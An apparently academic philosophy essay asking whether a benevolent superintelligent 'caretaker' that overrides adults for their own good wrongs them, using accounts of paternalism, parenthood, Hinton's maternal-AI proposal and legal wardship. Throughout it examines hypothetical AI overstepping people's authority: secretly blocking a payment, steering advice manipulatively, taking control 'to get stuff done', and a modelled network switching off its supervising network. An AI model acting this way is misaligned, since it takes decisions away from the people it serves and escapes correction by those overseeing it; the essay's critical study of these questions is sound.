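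Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, describes parents whose middle-aged daughter has moved back in with them. They decide that she would be better off if she ate her broccoli, and they urge her to eat it despite her protests. Darwall says that they would almost certainly be mistaken, but that their conduct would be objectionable even if they were right. For him, paternalism is wrong because it is care that disregards a person's authority to demand, within certain limits, that others let her make her own choices. The caretaker likewise gave Ruth's decision no authority and treated it as a hazard to be managed.

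The table applies the four accounts, in the same order, to five versions of Ruth's case.

| What the caretaker does | Substituted judgement | Negative judgement | Insulting message | Disregarded authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the payment secretly for her good | Wrong | Wrong | Not wrong while nobody knows | Wrong |
| Blocks it openly for her good | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong, unless the context removes the insult | Wrong |
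| Blocks it to protect other people from fraud, though she reasonably thinks it is for her good | Not wrong | Not wrong | Wrong | Not wrong, if her authority stops there |
| Lets her pay, but keeps urging her not to after she tells it to stop | Unclear | Wrong | Probably wrong | Wrong |
| Gives its opinion when she asks | Not wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong |

Turner argues against Cornell using cases like the secret block. He imagines a government that has always left people alone, until its ministers start to pass laws for citizens' own good while giving the public other reasons. On Cornell's theory this isn't paternalism, because nobody receives the message, and an insider who denounced it as paternalism would be mistaken. Turner finds this implausible, and Ruth's case supports him. If she discovered the truth ten years later, she would think the caretaker had wronged her when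 it stopped the payment, not when she found out.

Turner also argues that, on Cornell's theory, a government could eliminate the wrong through public relations. Over several decades, it might persuade citizens to see its interventions as a sign of respect. They would no longer be insulted, but they would have no more control over their lives than before. A defender of Cornell could accept this, since a gesture that is rude in one country may be polite in another. But a superintelligence would presumably be very good at public relations. An objection that it could remove by changing people's sense of what is rude would be weak, so the objector does better to rely on Shiffrin or Darwall.

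### Whether a true judgement can insult

The caretaker was right about the vineyard. Several critics have asked how a judgement can wrong someone if the evidence supports it, and Turner credits David Enoch with the most detailed discussion of this question. We normally think that beliefs should be based on evidence. If the evidence shows that Ruth is about to lose her savings, it seems odd to say the caretaker owes her a more flattering belief.

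Anne-Sofie Greisen Højlund has replied to Enoch that the value of equal relations raises the standard of proof for paternalistic beliefs. In a passage that Turner quotes, she holds that such beliefs are objectionable unless "approximately conclusive evidence" supports them. This rule is sensible for paternalistic humans, who are often sure of things on weak evidence, but it doesn't protect Ruth from the caretaker, which has the kind of evidence Højlund requires.

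Quong could instead answer that the wrong lies in diminishing Ruth's moral status and not in the belief alone. But Turner doubts that the belief diminishes her moral status, since saying that someone has made an error in using an ability doesn't imply that she lacks it. He quotes the philosopher Peter de Marneffe, who observes that errors in practical judgement are normal and that attributing one to somebody "does not imply that he is stupid". Turner says a critic could reasonably reject the whole idea of respecting people's equal moral status if it meant pretending that they were equally good at making prudent choices. He suspects that Quong's real concern is social status, which does suffer when neighbours learn that someone needs managing. Volberg (2015), in *Implications of Paternalism and Buck-passing*, adds that Quong's account would place impossible demands on us if we also have a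 duty to reduce wrongness in the world.

Cornell accepts that the paternalist may know better but denies that knowing better is a defence. A stranger who tells you in the street that you are overweight has insulted you even if you are. Nobody would tell the Queen of England that she had a stain on her clothes, even if it were obvious. He suggests that respecting people sometimes means overlooking their failings, or at least not pointing them out.

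But your doctor can tell you that you are overweight without insulting you. The words and the facts are the same, but your weight is the doctor's business and not the stranger's. So whether a true remark is insulting often depends on whether the speaker was entitled to make it. If paternalism insults people in the same way, Cornell's theory needs an account of what is whose business, and Shiffrin and Darwall begin with one.

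Cornell also thinks that people should be humble about their own judgement. It would be arrogant to object whenever a wife serves vegetables or a government requires motorcycle helmets, because a limited claim to know better is compatible with treating someone as an equal. He objects instead to a claim of "wholesale superiority". The caretaker is assumed to have that kind of superiority, so its care is objectionable by his standard even when each intervention is mild. Yet humility would also require people to admit that the caretaker is superior. Cornell's two principles conflict here because he wrote about human beings, none of whom knows better than everyone else about nearly everything.

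### The expert and the letter

A human expert is a useful comparison because nobody thinks of experts as a superior kind of being. Suppose Ruth's friend Martin spent forty years auditing wineries and is exactly as reliable about vineyards as the caretaker. Ruth gives him a letter to post with her cheque inside. He reads the business plan, sees that the vineyard will fail, and leaves the letter in his coat until it is too late.

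Ruth might be glad of the money and still tell Martin that he had no right to do it. Being more reliable doesn't seem to give him that right. If he were right about vineyards 99 times in 100 instead of 70, she would have more reason to ask his opinion before writing the cheque, but he would have no more right to keep the letter. If competence gave people authority over others' affairs, there should be some level of reliability at which he gained the right to keep it.

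One might answer that there is such a level, and that we overlook it because human experts never reach it. In *Against Autonomy*, Conly defends laws that force people to do what is good for them by citing interventions that readers already accept, such as stopping a person who is about to drink anti-freeze, thinking it is a sports drink. *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* discusses John Stuart Mill's similar example of a man about to step onto a bridge that will collapse. In both examples, knowing better does seem to license physical force.

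However, these people don't know what they are doing. The man at the bridge wants to reach the other side, and once he knows about the danger there is no further reason to hold him. The philosopher Joel Feinberg concluded that stopping him isn't really paternalism. The caretaker could have treated Ruth the same way by delaying the payment for a day and telling her what it knew. If she still wanted to pay, her case would no longer resemble Mill's, and the caretaker's superior knowledge would not justify any further interference.

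If people have authority over their lives only because they are the best judges of their own good, a caretaker who judges better defeats their claim to it. Sládeček (2024), in *What is wrong with anti-paternalism?*, thinks that the argument from best judgement can be restated for particular situations in which a person's own judgement should be decisive. Marriage may be one, since marrying the same person would be different if someone else had made the choice for you. Bankruptcy isn't, because the vineyard would have failed whoever chose it.

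On the other view, authority over one's life is more like ownership. Parry (2024), in *Why Paternalism is Wrong (When it is Wrong)*, compares it to each person's right to control whether others may use their body or property, and says that competent people have it. Someone who plays the piano badly doesn't have to give her piano to a better pianist. Competence matters only as a threshold, so someone who understands a payment well enough to make it keeps control of her money even if someone else would make better decisions about it.

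This fits most people's reaction to Martin better than the best-judge view does, although it doesn't show how much weight the authority should have. *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (Groll, 2012) argues that respecting a mature person's will about her own good does not necessarily mean doing what she wills because she wills it. Birks (2018) likewise rejects the common view that paternalism is wrong, all things considered, whenever it interferes with a person's autonomy. Ruth's authority may be real and still give way if the alternative is bad enough, and losing 80,000 is much worse than eating no broccoli.

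### Critics who think that something else explains the wrong

Birks (2014), in *Moral Status and the Wrongness of Paternalism*, argues that the appeal to moral status is too narrow and too broad. It is too narrow because it can't explain what is wrong with strong paternalism, which usually means overriding a person's ends and not just their choice of means. The climber, for example, minds that the caretaker has rejected something he cares about, and he would mind just as much if it praised his reasoning. Quong could say that the caretaker still judges the climber negatively, because it thinks he has misjudged his own good, but this is a poor description of what the climber minds.

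Birks thinks the argument is too broad because it doesn't explain why some cases are worse than others. If the wrong is always a denial of equal status, it is hard to see why preventing a marriage is worse than hiding a packet of cigarettes. A defender can reply that the marriage matters more to the person who loses it, but then its importance explains the difference, rather than status. This is less of a problem for Cornell's view, since some insults are worse than others.

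De Marneffe grants that paternalism can seem infantilising but thinks that much of it isn't. In our society, some freedoms, such as the freedom to marry, stand for being an adult, while the freedom to drive without a seat belt doesn't. Cornell replies that the kind of freedom is one factor among many. In George Eliot's *Middlemarch*, Casaubon leaves his estate to his wife Dorothea on condition that she doesn't marry Will Ladislaw. The condition forbids her nothing and would let her keep the estate if she married anyone else, but it wounds her deeply because it singles him out. De Marneffe's point would still excuse much of what the caretaker does, such as fitting guards to people's saws. It probably wouldn't excuse blocking Ruth's payment, because control of one's own money seems to be one of the freedoms that stand for adulthood.

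Turner's criticism, that the insult is only a sign of lost autonomy, is more threatening to the objector. Cornell compares two husbands whose wives work too much. One turns up at his wife's office, refuses to take no for an answer and takes her sailing for the weekend. The other hides his wife's work phone, rearranges her office and doesn't pass on messages. Cornell finds the second husband's conduct worse because it expresses a general doubt about his wife's judgement, even though each of his tricks is easier to resist. Turner agrees that it is worse, but because of its effect on her autonomy. On Turner's account, how much an interference reduces autonomy depends on its force, the number of choices it affects and the value of the options it removes. The second wife loses more autonomy because she loses control over her whole working life rather than a single weekend.

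If Turner is right, Ruth's complaint is about losing control of her life, and the objector has not yet found a separate complaint about status. On his theory, the insult and the loss of autonomy should grow together, and they usually do. If the caretaker had blocked just one payment of 80, Ruth would have lost very little and had little to be angry about.

Care can insult someone without reducing her autonomy. *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, drawing on Groll, describes a paternalist who complies with a person's wishes only because frustrating them would itself set back her interests. Suppose the caretaker lets Ruth's payment through because it has calculated that disappointment would do her slightly more harm than bankruptcy. She has lost no autonomy on this occasion, since she did what she chose. But if she learned of the calculation, she could fairly say that the caretaker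 had never treated the decision as hers and had considered her wishes only as a fact about her to allow for.

That looks like a complaint purely about status, though not a very serious one. Even Turner finds it disturbing that the second husband regards his wife as "an object to be managed", and denies only that this is what makes paternalism wrong. The wardship objector doesn't have to settle that dispute, because the objection is about what it is to be in someone's care and doesn't need a theory of every paternalistic act.

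### Whether an insult needs a peer

Ruth would have an extra reason to be angry with Martin, who has lost money on friends' businesses himself yet sets himself above her. Turner separates two comparisons that a paternalist might make: "I can judge what is good for you better than you can" and "I run my life better than you run yours". Turner argues that the second matters to us only when it comes from a potential social peer. The state, considered apart from the people who work for it, can't make the second comparison because it "doesn't drink Coke or wear seatbelts". Politicians and officials do both, and citizens can reasonably mind if such people hold them in contempt.

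Like the state, the caretaker has no savings to lose and no cousin to please, so hearing that it judges investments better than she does need not hurt Ruth any more than losing to a chess program. Unlike the state, it is a single mind, which could wish the people in its care well and still find them faintly ridiculous. Turner says that a paternalistic government must give citizens reason to believe that it doesn't look down on them. A caretaker would owe people the same assurance, but they would find it harder to check.

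Even contempt may not insult people if it comes from a being far enough above them. In the Book of Job, God answers Job's complaints by asking where he was when God laid the foundations of the earth. This is a very blunt assertion of complete superiority, yet Job gives way without protesting at the insult. But believers think God has authority over Job as his creator, as well as greater knowledge. A superintelligence could not claim a creator's authority over the people who built it.

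The complaint about authority doesn't have to be against a peer. Anyone who can recognise a person's authority can fail to do so, and the caretaker, unlike a flood, can follow Ruth's reasons and answer them. "Usurpation" may describe what the caretaker does to her better than "insult", because an insult depends partly on who delivers it, but the money was Ruth's no matter who took charge of it.

### Advice, added options and requests

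If the wrong is taking over a person's decision, a caretaker could avoid it by giving advice and letting the person decide. When Ruth asks about the vineyard, it tells her that the business will fail, and she decides what to do. She has already granted that it may know better by asking, so its answer implies nothing further about her.

Unsolicited advice is less innocent. Cornell suggests testing this by politely telling everyone in the queue at a McDonald's the nutritional facts about their food. But a single warning about a bankruptcy is kind, and most people would want it. The parents in Darwall's example go wrong by continuing after their daughter has objected.

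Adding to people's options can also be objectionable. De Marneffe imagines a government that offers gay people free psychotherapy to change their sexual orientation, sincerely aiming to make them happier. The offer removes no choices, but some people would still find it objectionably paternalistic. Quong similarly objects to a state that subsidises visits to a natural park, because it treats all citizens as though they couldn't learn to appreciate nature without a payment. He is more lenient towards a friend who offers you $50 to go, since the friend probably knows you well enough to have a reason. Turner argues that the subsidy is more respectful than the friend's offer, because a subsidy for everybody implies no judgement about anyone in particular.

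Turner seems right about the park, but the therapy example shows that a general offer can also demean people if it treats something about them as a defect. A caretaker could offer everyone an insured savings account without demeaning anyone. Offering one only to people it had marked as gullible would be harder to defend, even if they could refuse.

People can also ask a caretaker to overrule them. Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and the sailors didn't insult him by doing so. If Ruth had told the caretaker years earlier to block any payment above half her savings, it would have been carrying out her decision when it stopped the cheque. The four accounts, like Carter's argument about opacity, would then give her little to complain about.

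A caretaker that only gave advice would do less good than it could, because Ruth might listen carefully and still lose the 80,000. A superintelligence would also find it hard to *merely* advise. It might know which facts about vineyards would change her mind, and in what order to mention them. If it chose its words to steer her decision, she would sign or not sign as it had planned. It could reduce the problem by telling her what a good accountant would tell any client and then answering whatever she asked.

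## Children and parents

In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Las Vegas that superintelligent systems should care for people as mothers care for their babies (Egan, *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive*). He expects that any attempt to keep such systems submissive will fail, because they will be much smarter than we are. He knows of only one case in which a less intelligent being guides a more intelligent one, "a mother being controlled by her baby", so he wants developers to build something like maternal instinct into machines.

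In an interview published as *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), Hinton said a motherly machine could rewrite its own code to stop caring about us. He thinks it wouldn't want to, just as most mothers would refuse to switch off their instincts. He expects the heads of technology companies to dislike the idea, because "we're the babies". He made the comparison again in Tenerife in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*.

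A baby controls its mother only in a loose sense. Its crying gets her out of bed, but it doesn't choose its own bedtime, food or doctor. She works for the baby's good, and she decides what that good requires. This is very close to the caretaker case, and Hinton seems to accept the consequence. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that a superintelligence much smarter than us would often take control away "because that's the way to get stuff done", even if it was very benevolent. *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles* (Boran, 2026) quotes another of his reasons for preferring AI mothers to AI assistants, "you can't fire your mother", which a wardship objector could raise as a complaint.

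Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who created the ImageNet database, answered Hinton at the same conference. She called for AI that preserves "human dignity and human agency", and said that no human "should be asked or should choose to let go of our dignity". The words "or should choose" imply that people's consent wouldn't make the arrangement acceptable. But Li didn't explain why being cared for would cost people their dignity. She also thinks of AI as a tool, and said so again in 2026, as Buntz (2026) reports in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*. A tool can't be anyone's mother, so part of her disagreement with Hinton is about what these machines will become. If he is right that nobody could keep a superintelligence submissive, refusing to be its babies would not put us in charge of it. But his argument is about survival, and an AI mother would still be our superior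 even if she might be the safest one we could have.

Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, tried to model the idea formally, but with the machine as the child. A "mother" network trains a second network to put other people's needs before its own rewards, and then leaves. In the main test world, people become thirsty and ask for water, which the second network can bring, neglect to bring or replace if it is poisoned. One experiment added a second world where the danger was a harmful word, and the protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. So care can survive further learning, at least in a very small world. But the people in the model never refuse the water or grow up, and its list of harms doesn't include overruling someone. The model tests whether a machine could go on caring for people, but doesn't address what position they would hold as its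 children.

### Why parents' authority does not degrade

John Locke discussed parents' authority in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) because royalists had compared kings to fathers. He wrote that children are not born in a state of full equality, "though they are born to it". He argued that parents have power over their children because they have a duty to look after them until the children can look after themselves. He compared this power to swaddling clothes, which children outgrow.

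Locke held that a son becomes free when he understands the law well enough to live by it, as his father did before him. He doesn't have to become as wise as his father. A brilliant judge has no more authority over his own dim son of thirty than over anyone else's son of that age. By this standard the climber came of age long ago, and he wouldn't become a minor again if a cleverer mind arrived.

In *Childhood and Personhood*, Schapiro explains more fully why cleverness is the wrong test. She imagines a father who lets his two-year-old daughter choose her pyjamas. If the girl insists on a thin pair on a cold night, he will try to persuade her to change and then, if necessary, make her wear something warmer. If he did the same to his wife, she could rightly object that he was treating her like a child, even if she would otherwise be cold.

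One explanation of the difference, which Schapiro calls the proficiency argument, is that children choose badly. She thinks this can't satisfy anyone who firmly opposes paternalism towards adults. We let an injured man refuse treatment that would save his life, and an illiterate woman decline reading lessons, even when their choices are unwise. Schapiro prefers the attributability argument, that a child's choices are not yet fully her own. The daughter has strong wishes, but she hasn't yet become someone who can decide which of them represent her, so her father can overrule her without overruling a settled will. Schapiro sees childhood as a condition that people have to outgrow, and thinks adults must help children "work their way out of childhood" (quoted in PLATO's *what is a child*).

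The caretaker could easily use the proficiency argument, because it chooses better than everyone. The attributability argument is much less useful to it, because Ruth's decision to invest in her cousin's vineyard was as much her own as any decision could be, even if she judged vineyards badly.

Schapiro allows some exceptions for adults. A severely depressed woman who wants to quit a job she normally loves may not be herself, and a friend might be justified in distracting her until the mood passes. Owen might say something similar about his betting. But this would justify helping him until he was himself again, not supervising everyone for life.

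The caretaker might reply that no human is ever quite herself, since people follow fashions and break their resolutions. PLATO raises a related difficulty, that Schapiro's definition of an adult doesn't match our ordinary judgements about who is a child, since some teenagers know their own minds and some people of fifty don't. Nearly everyone would count as a child under a demanding enough standard, but the caretaker would then have to apply that standard to blame as well. In another of Schapiro's examples, a six-year-old draws on her father's desk with a marker. He makes her apologise, but feels disappointment rather than the resentment he would feel towards his wife. A caretaker that held the climber fully responsible for his promises and his carelessness couldn't consistently call him a child when he reached the gate.

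Schapiro also points out that the question of paternalism hardly arises with young infants. An infant has no settled opinion about what others should do for it, so there is no real difference between imposing help and offering it. Hinton's picture seems innocent because a newborn has no decisions to override. Adults do, so people under a superintelligence would be more like the wife in the thin pyjamas than like the baby.

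In a 1980 essay, Joel Feinberg argued that children have a "right to an open future". Some rights belong to the adult the child will become, and other people can violate them while she is still a child. A baby can't yet walk down the street, but someone who crippled her would violate her right to do so later. Parents hold such rights in trust, which is why they may make a child go to school against her will.

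The caretaker could use this argument to say that a locked gate protects the climber's future, because he will have no options if he dies. However, a trustee eventually has to hand over what he holds. If the climber can't control his future at forty, it is hard to see when he will be able to. Adults are also entitled to narrow their own futures, and much of what they value requires it. A woman who spends ten years learning the cello gives up most of the other things she could have done with the time.

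### What a caretaker could share with parents

Four features of ordinary parenthood help to explain why it leaves a child's standing intact. A caretaker could have some of them.

| Feature | What it does for the child | Could a caretaker share it? |
|---|---|---|
| It ends | Makes obedience a stage of life and not a rank | Yes, if it gave up its power at a fixed point |
| The child becomes an equal of the same kind | Gives parents a reason to treat her as a future peer | Equality yes, if it gave up its authority; sameness of kind only if people changed a great deal |
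| Parents answer to others | Lets someone object on her behalf | Yes, if people or other machines had power over it |
| Parents were once children | Means that people take turns | Only in part: humans may have trained it, but they would never take its place |

Some features of parents' authority matter more than others to whether it degrades their children. If a father set a curfew for his sound-minded forty-year-old daughter, most people would find her position degrading, even if he had once been a child himself and answered to a court. If robots, which were never children, ran a boarding school that every pupil left at eighteen as a citizen with the same rights as anyone else, the upbringing would be peculiar but not obviously degrading. So the most important feature seems to be that parents' authority ends in equality. The robots' school also suggests that the ruler and the ruled don't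 have to be of the same kind, as long as the pupils really do leave.

Making parents answer to other adults mainly protects children from bad parents. Hinton thinks that only other "AI mothers" could control one that went rogue. Such an arrangement might keep people safe, but it would do less for their standing. The adults who supervise parents belong to a community that the child will join, and at eighteen she may sit on a jury herself. If superintelligences supervised one another, humans would be more like zoo animals, which never join the keepers who inspect their zoos.

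Children can grow up to become parents, which makes people more equal over a whole life than they are at any one time. Someone who obeys her parents for eighteen years may later have children who obey her. Humans would never trade places with a superintelligent caretaker, even though each generation would still grow up and raise the next.

### Rulers as parents

In a 1793 essay on theory and practice, Immanuel Kant attacked paternal government, in which a kind ruler treats his subjects as children who can't tell what is good for them and must wait for him to decide how they should be happy. Kant called this "the greatest conceivable despotism". He thought people should be free to look for happiness in their own way, as long as they leave others the same freedom.

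Kant's argument doesn't depend on the ruler making mistakes, although he had in mind human rulers, who are often wrong about other people's happiness. A defender therefore can't answer it just by saying that a ruler would nearly always be right. Schapiro explains that, for Kant, reasoning is the ability to govern oneself by laws of one's own, not just a useful intellectual skill. A ruler's greater skill would not show that his subjects lacked that ability. Much of Kant's complaint is about lost freedom, which is closer to Sparrow's argument. His complaint about status is that the ruler classes adults as minors, as empires later did with whole peoples.

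In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), Alexis de Tocqueville imagined a gentle power that would provide for its citizens' needs, arrange their pleasures and manage their affairs. It would resemble a parent's authority if it prepared people for adulthood, he wrote, but it would try instead "to keep them in perpetual childhood". The citizens would console themselves that they had chosen their guardians, but voting would free them from their dependence only long enough to choose a master.

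Tocqueville feared that this power would weaken people's wills, which is a complaint about stunted abilities. To find out whether anything else is wrong with it, we can suppose that people keep their abilities. An able, well-educated man of thirty might have trustees who control his inheritance and will never release it. He has lost no ability, but his signature isn't enough to settle the purchase of a horse, because the seller has to ask the trustees whether the agreement will stand.

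Children's promises are provisional because their parents can cancel them. Promises between people under a caretaker would be provisional in the same way. If Ruth promised to pay her cousin 80,000, and the cousin knew how the caretaker worked, she would have to treat this as a promise to pay unless the caretaker objected. This loss is more specific than dependence, since passengers depend on a pilot who has no power to cancel their promises. It is also a loss of social status, because it changes what other people can take someone's word to mean.

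A welfarist might answer that the caretaker could compensate anyone it let down, so the cousin could count on the money either way. That would be good for her, but she would then be relying on the caretaker, and Ruth's promise would matter even less. The loss could be small if the caretaker intervened only once in ten years, but it would be large if people got used to checking with it first.

### Whether a lasting childhood would be bad

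The argument so far has treated perpetual childhood as something to avoid. The philosopher Loren Lomasky calls remaining a child for life "a personal misfortune of the utmost gravity". Gheaus (2015), in *Unfinished Adults and Defective Children*, quotes him as an extreme example of the view that a child is only an unfinished adult. She argues that childhood has goods of its own. If she is right, a defender of the caretaker might wonder why anyone should hurry to leave it.

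Gheaus uses Samantha Brennan's test of whether we would give children a pill that made them adults at once. In Gheaus's version, the pill replaces a reasonably good childhood with the same number of years of good adulthood, in a society that makes room for both. She thinks it would be irrational to take it. Children are generally more curious and imaginative than adults, and better at asking basic philosophical questions. One child asked what the big bang was in. Children can also experiment with interests and friendships without the long-term consequences that adults face.

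Patrick Tomlin doubts that children's visible delight shows that they are happier than adults, since they also show more misery. Gheaus replies that adults have learned to hide their misery. This is a fair answer, but it means only that outward signs are a poor way to compare children's happiness with adults'. *On the Complementarity of the Ages of Life* makes a more basic criticism, arguing that Schapiro's view of childhood as a predicament would make instant adulthood desirable, and that existing accounts of the goods of childhood cannot defeat this implication.

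Even if Gheaus is right about childhood, she gives little support to lifelong wardship. She attributes children's gifts partly to their brains, where the parts that control attention and impulses are still developing. Adults under a caretaker would have adult brains, so they would get a child's position without a child's imagination. She also values childhood because a life is richer if it contains different kinds of goods, but this counts equally against skipping childhood and against never leaving it.

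The freedom to experiment is different, because a caretaker could give it to adults. Gheaus thinks adults can enjoy the goods of childhood too, though less fully, partly because somebody has to do the work that keeps everyone alive. If a machine did that work, a woman of fifty could spend three years trying to become a potter, fail, and still have a house. This would be a great benefit, but the caretaker could provide it without having the power to override her.

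The goods of childhood also mostly contribute to welfare, whereas the wardship objection is about status, so the objector can agree that childhood is delightful. As Schapiro (1999) writes in *What is a child?*, treating someone like a child is wrong on the face of it unless the person is one. Being a happy child is no misfortune, but it doesn't follow that anyone may put an adult back in a child's position.

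### Growing up through enhancement

Defenders can also accept that permanent childhood is bad and reply that wardship need not be permanent. If a superintelligence could gradually improve people's minds, they might eventually manage without it. Wardship would then be a stage, like ordinary childhood. In Waldron's terms, it would be a condition-status rather than a lifelong sortal-status.

Whether people could outgrow the caretaker's guardianship depends on what counts as adulthood. Suppose an able adult scores 130 for reasoning, the caretaker scores 10,000, and enhancement multiplies the adult's score by ten every decade. If adulthood meant reaching a fixed score of 10,000, she would be free in about nineteen years. But if it meant catching up with the caretaker, and the caretaker improved at the same rate, she would never get there, like a girl whose parents raised the age of majority by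 a year on each of her birthdays. The caretaker's score would always be about 77 times hers.

The defender therefore needs a fixed threshold of competence. But we can then fairly ask why people haven't already passed it, as they have passed Locke's. A higher threshold might be right for operating a reactor, but not for making decisions about one's own life.

Growing up also differs from enhancement because children don't have to choose it. A woman who liked her mind as it was would have to change it or remain a minor, which is a lot to ask of someone who is already an adult. If the change was sudden, the person who benefited might not be her. Gheaus raises this difficulty about Brennan's pill, which would remove childhood. If childhood is part of what makes someone the adult she is, the pill could not produce the same adult. Slow enhancement would largely avoid this problem, since people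 remain the same person through a great deal of gradual change.

People who declined enhancement might also face a new kind of pity. Gheaus cites Frances Kamm's remark that if science let people bypass infancy, we might feel sorry for those who went through it. Enhanced people, like the post-persons of DeGrazia's story, might come to see everyone else as having chosen to remain children. So enhancement could free some people from wardship and make it more embarrassing for the rest. The offer would still be worth having, but it would be much better if people could refuse it without losing authority over their own lives.

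### The frail parent

Families contain another relationship between unequal minds, one that fits the history of AI better. Suppose a widow of eighty-five lives with her son, a doctor. He is stronger and quicker than she is, manages the house and knows far more about her heart. She will depend on him until she dies, and she will never catch up with him. Yet as long as her mind is sound, he asks her what she wants. If she refuses an operation, he may argue with her at length, but he doesn't secretly drug her.

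The mother's dependence is permanent and her son is more able than she is, but she isn't his ward. This suggests that permanent dependence on someone more able isn't enough to make care degrading. Her position would change if he had the power to overrule her. People made the machines and trained them, largely on human writing, so a superintelligence's relation to humanity could be seen as roughly like the son's to his mother. If it followed his example, it could provide everything the caretaker provides while leaving the gate open.

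The comparison has limits. The widow ran her own life for sixty years and brought up the son who now looks after her, whereas people born under a superintelligence would have done neither. Her son can also expect to grow old himself, unlike a superintelligence. Some old people hate depending on their children, however tactful the children are, so being the parent may not prevent someone from feeling a loss of status.

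A machine that cared for people wouldn't necessarily behave like a good son either. In another part of Balogh's model, a network learning to care can switch off the mother network that teaches it. It does so if its reward for caring is less than about 82 per cent of its reward for its own task, although it still avoids the harms that the mother network taught it to avoid. Kindness to people in general and deference to those who brought it up are separate dispositions, so developers who wanted both would have to train for both.

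## Legal wards, patients and citizens

The widow can refuse an operation because the law leaves a competent adult in charge of her own body and affairs. In eighteenth-century England, she would have lost much of that authority when she married and regained it when her husband died. Judges and governments have made wards of many other competent adults, usually saying it was for their good, so there is a record of what wardship involved.

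### Wives, tribes and mandated peoples

Coverture was the legal condition of a married woman under English common law. The jurist William Blackstone explained in his *Commentaries* of 1765 (extracted in *William Blackstone on Marriage and Coverture*) that husband and wife were one person in law, so her "very being or legal existence" was suspended during the marriage. Her husband had to supply her with necessaries and pay any debts she ran up for them. If somebody injured her, she could sue only with his agreement and in both their names. Her deeds were void or at least voidable, with a few exceptions. One was a kind of property transfer, for which an examiner first had to question her alone to learn whether she was acting freely. Blackstone thought even these disabilities were "for the most part intended for her protection and benefit". He was generalising, and courts adjusted the rules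 in particular cases, but much of this law lasted well into the nineteenth century.

The rules didn't depend on any finding about a woman's mind. An unmarried woman of thirty could sign a lease, but she lost that power when she married. If the Crown then banished her husband, Blackstone says, she could sue and be sued as a single woman, because it would be unreasonable to leave her without a remedy.

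The Cherokees were in a similar position in 1831, when they asked the US Supreme Court to stop the state of Georgia from taking over their territory. The official report, *Cherokee Nation v. State of Georgia*, summarises their case that they had schools and a constitution with a legislature, an executive and courts, and that Georgia had passed laws annulling theirs and barring Indians from testifying in most cases that involved white people. Chief Justice Marshall, in *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia*, reported that most of the judges accepted that the Cherokees were capable of governing themselves. He nevertheless called the tribes "domestic dependent nations" and compared their relation to the United States to "that of a ward to his guardian". He concluded that the Cherokee Nation was not a foreign state and therefore could not sue. If it had rights, he wrote, this was not the tribunal in which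 to assert them. The Cherokees were thus called wards but lacked the main protection an orphan had, which was being able to take a dishonest guardian to court.

A year later, in *Worcester v. Georgia*, the US Supreme Court described dependence differently, holding that a weaker power doesn't surrender its right to self-government by taking a stronger one's protection. Justice Thompson had already said much the same in his dissent in the first case. The Cherokees had agreed in a treaty that Congress should manage "all their affairs", but the Court read this as referring mainly to trade, reasoning that no nation would give up its independence in a phrase slipped into an article about something else. Despite the ruling, soldiers forced most of the Cherokees to move west in 1838, and thousands died.

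Judges later used the idea of wardship to justify federal power over the tribes. Congress had made it a federal crime for one Indian to murder another on a reservation, and a man charged with such a murder in California challenged the law. In *United States v. Kagama* (1886), Justice Miller admitted that the power to regulate commerce could hardly cover murder. He relied instead on the tribes' helplessness, which he said was largely due to how the federal government had dealt with them. From this helplessness, he wrote, "there arises the duty of protection, and with it the power". In November 2025 the Supreme Court declined to reconsider *Kagama*. Justice Gorsuch (2025), dissenting in *Veneno v. United States*, attributed the 1886 decision to "archaic colonial prejudices". He added that if a tribe wanted federal help with serious crimes, it could agree to that by treaty with the federal government.

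After the First World War, the victors applied the idea to the former colonies and territories of Germany and Turkey. Article 22 of the League of Nations Covenant placed peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" under the "tutelage" of advanced nations, as "a sacred trust of civilization". It graded them by their stage of development. Some formerly Turkish territories could expect independence once they could stand alone, whereas South West Africa could become practically part of the country that governed it. The guardians had to send the League annual reports. Only the formerly Turkish communities had a right to have their wishes considered, and only in the choice of a guardian. In 1919 Syrians told an American commission that they did not want France as their guardian, but France still received the mandate. Iraq became independent in 1932, but South West Africa, now Namibia, did not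 become independent until 1990.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill holds that society may compel a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, never just for the adult's own good. He excludes from this rule children, people who need others to take care of them, and "backward states of society", which he regards as still in their childhood. He says despotism over "barbarians" is legitimate if it aims at their improvement and achieves it, and that it must end once people can be guided by persuasion.

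Mill's exception helps the caretaker less than it seems to. It covers only people who cannot yet improve through free and equal discussion, and the climber passed that threshold long ago, as he passed Locke's. Mill's despot also has to work towards the end of his own rule, which a caretaker that overrides people for life does not do. But Mill's career shows why it matters who applies such a test. He spent thirty-five years with the East India Company, which ruled much of India, where people had been arguing about philosophy and law for well over two thousand years.

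### What this history can prove

The welfarist's reply about slavery applies to these cases too. The guardians were often wrong about their wards, and they profited from them. Husbands took control of their wives' money, and Georgia got the Cherokees' land. In the caretaker case, the guardian neither misjudges its wards nor profits from them.

However, false beliefs about incapacity only partly explain why wives and tribes were treated as wards. The common law let a woman make contracts before she married and again after her husband died, and Marshall called the Cherokees wards in the same opinion in which he accepted that they could govern themselves. Wives and tribes could therefore have proved their competence and still remained wards, so being underestimated wasn't the only thing wrong with their position.

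Exploitation is harder to set aside because it was nearly always present, so we have to imagine a case without it. Suppose that Anne, in 1790, has an honest husband who manages her inheritance better than she could and signs whatever she asks him to. She would still have good reason to want coverture abolished, since he might change or fall into debt. If we stipulate that he never will, most of that reason disappears. The remaining reason is that a builder who wants a binding promise from Anne has to get it from her husband. In that respect she is like Ruth and the heir with trustees.

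Many people will think Anne still has a complaint, and the objector can fairly appeal to that judgement. But the judgement isn't a historical finding, because no married woman ever had such a guarantee.

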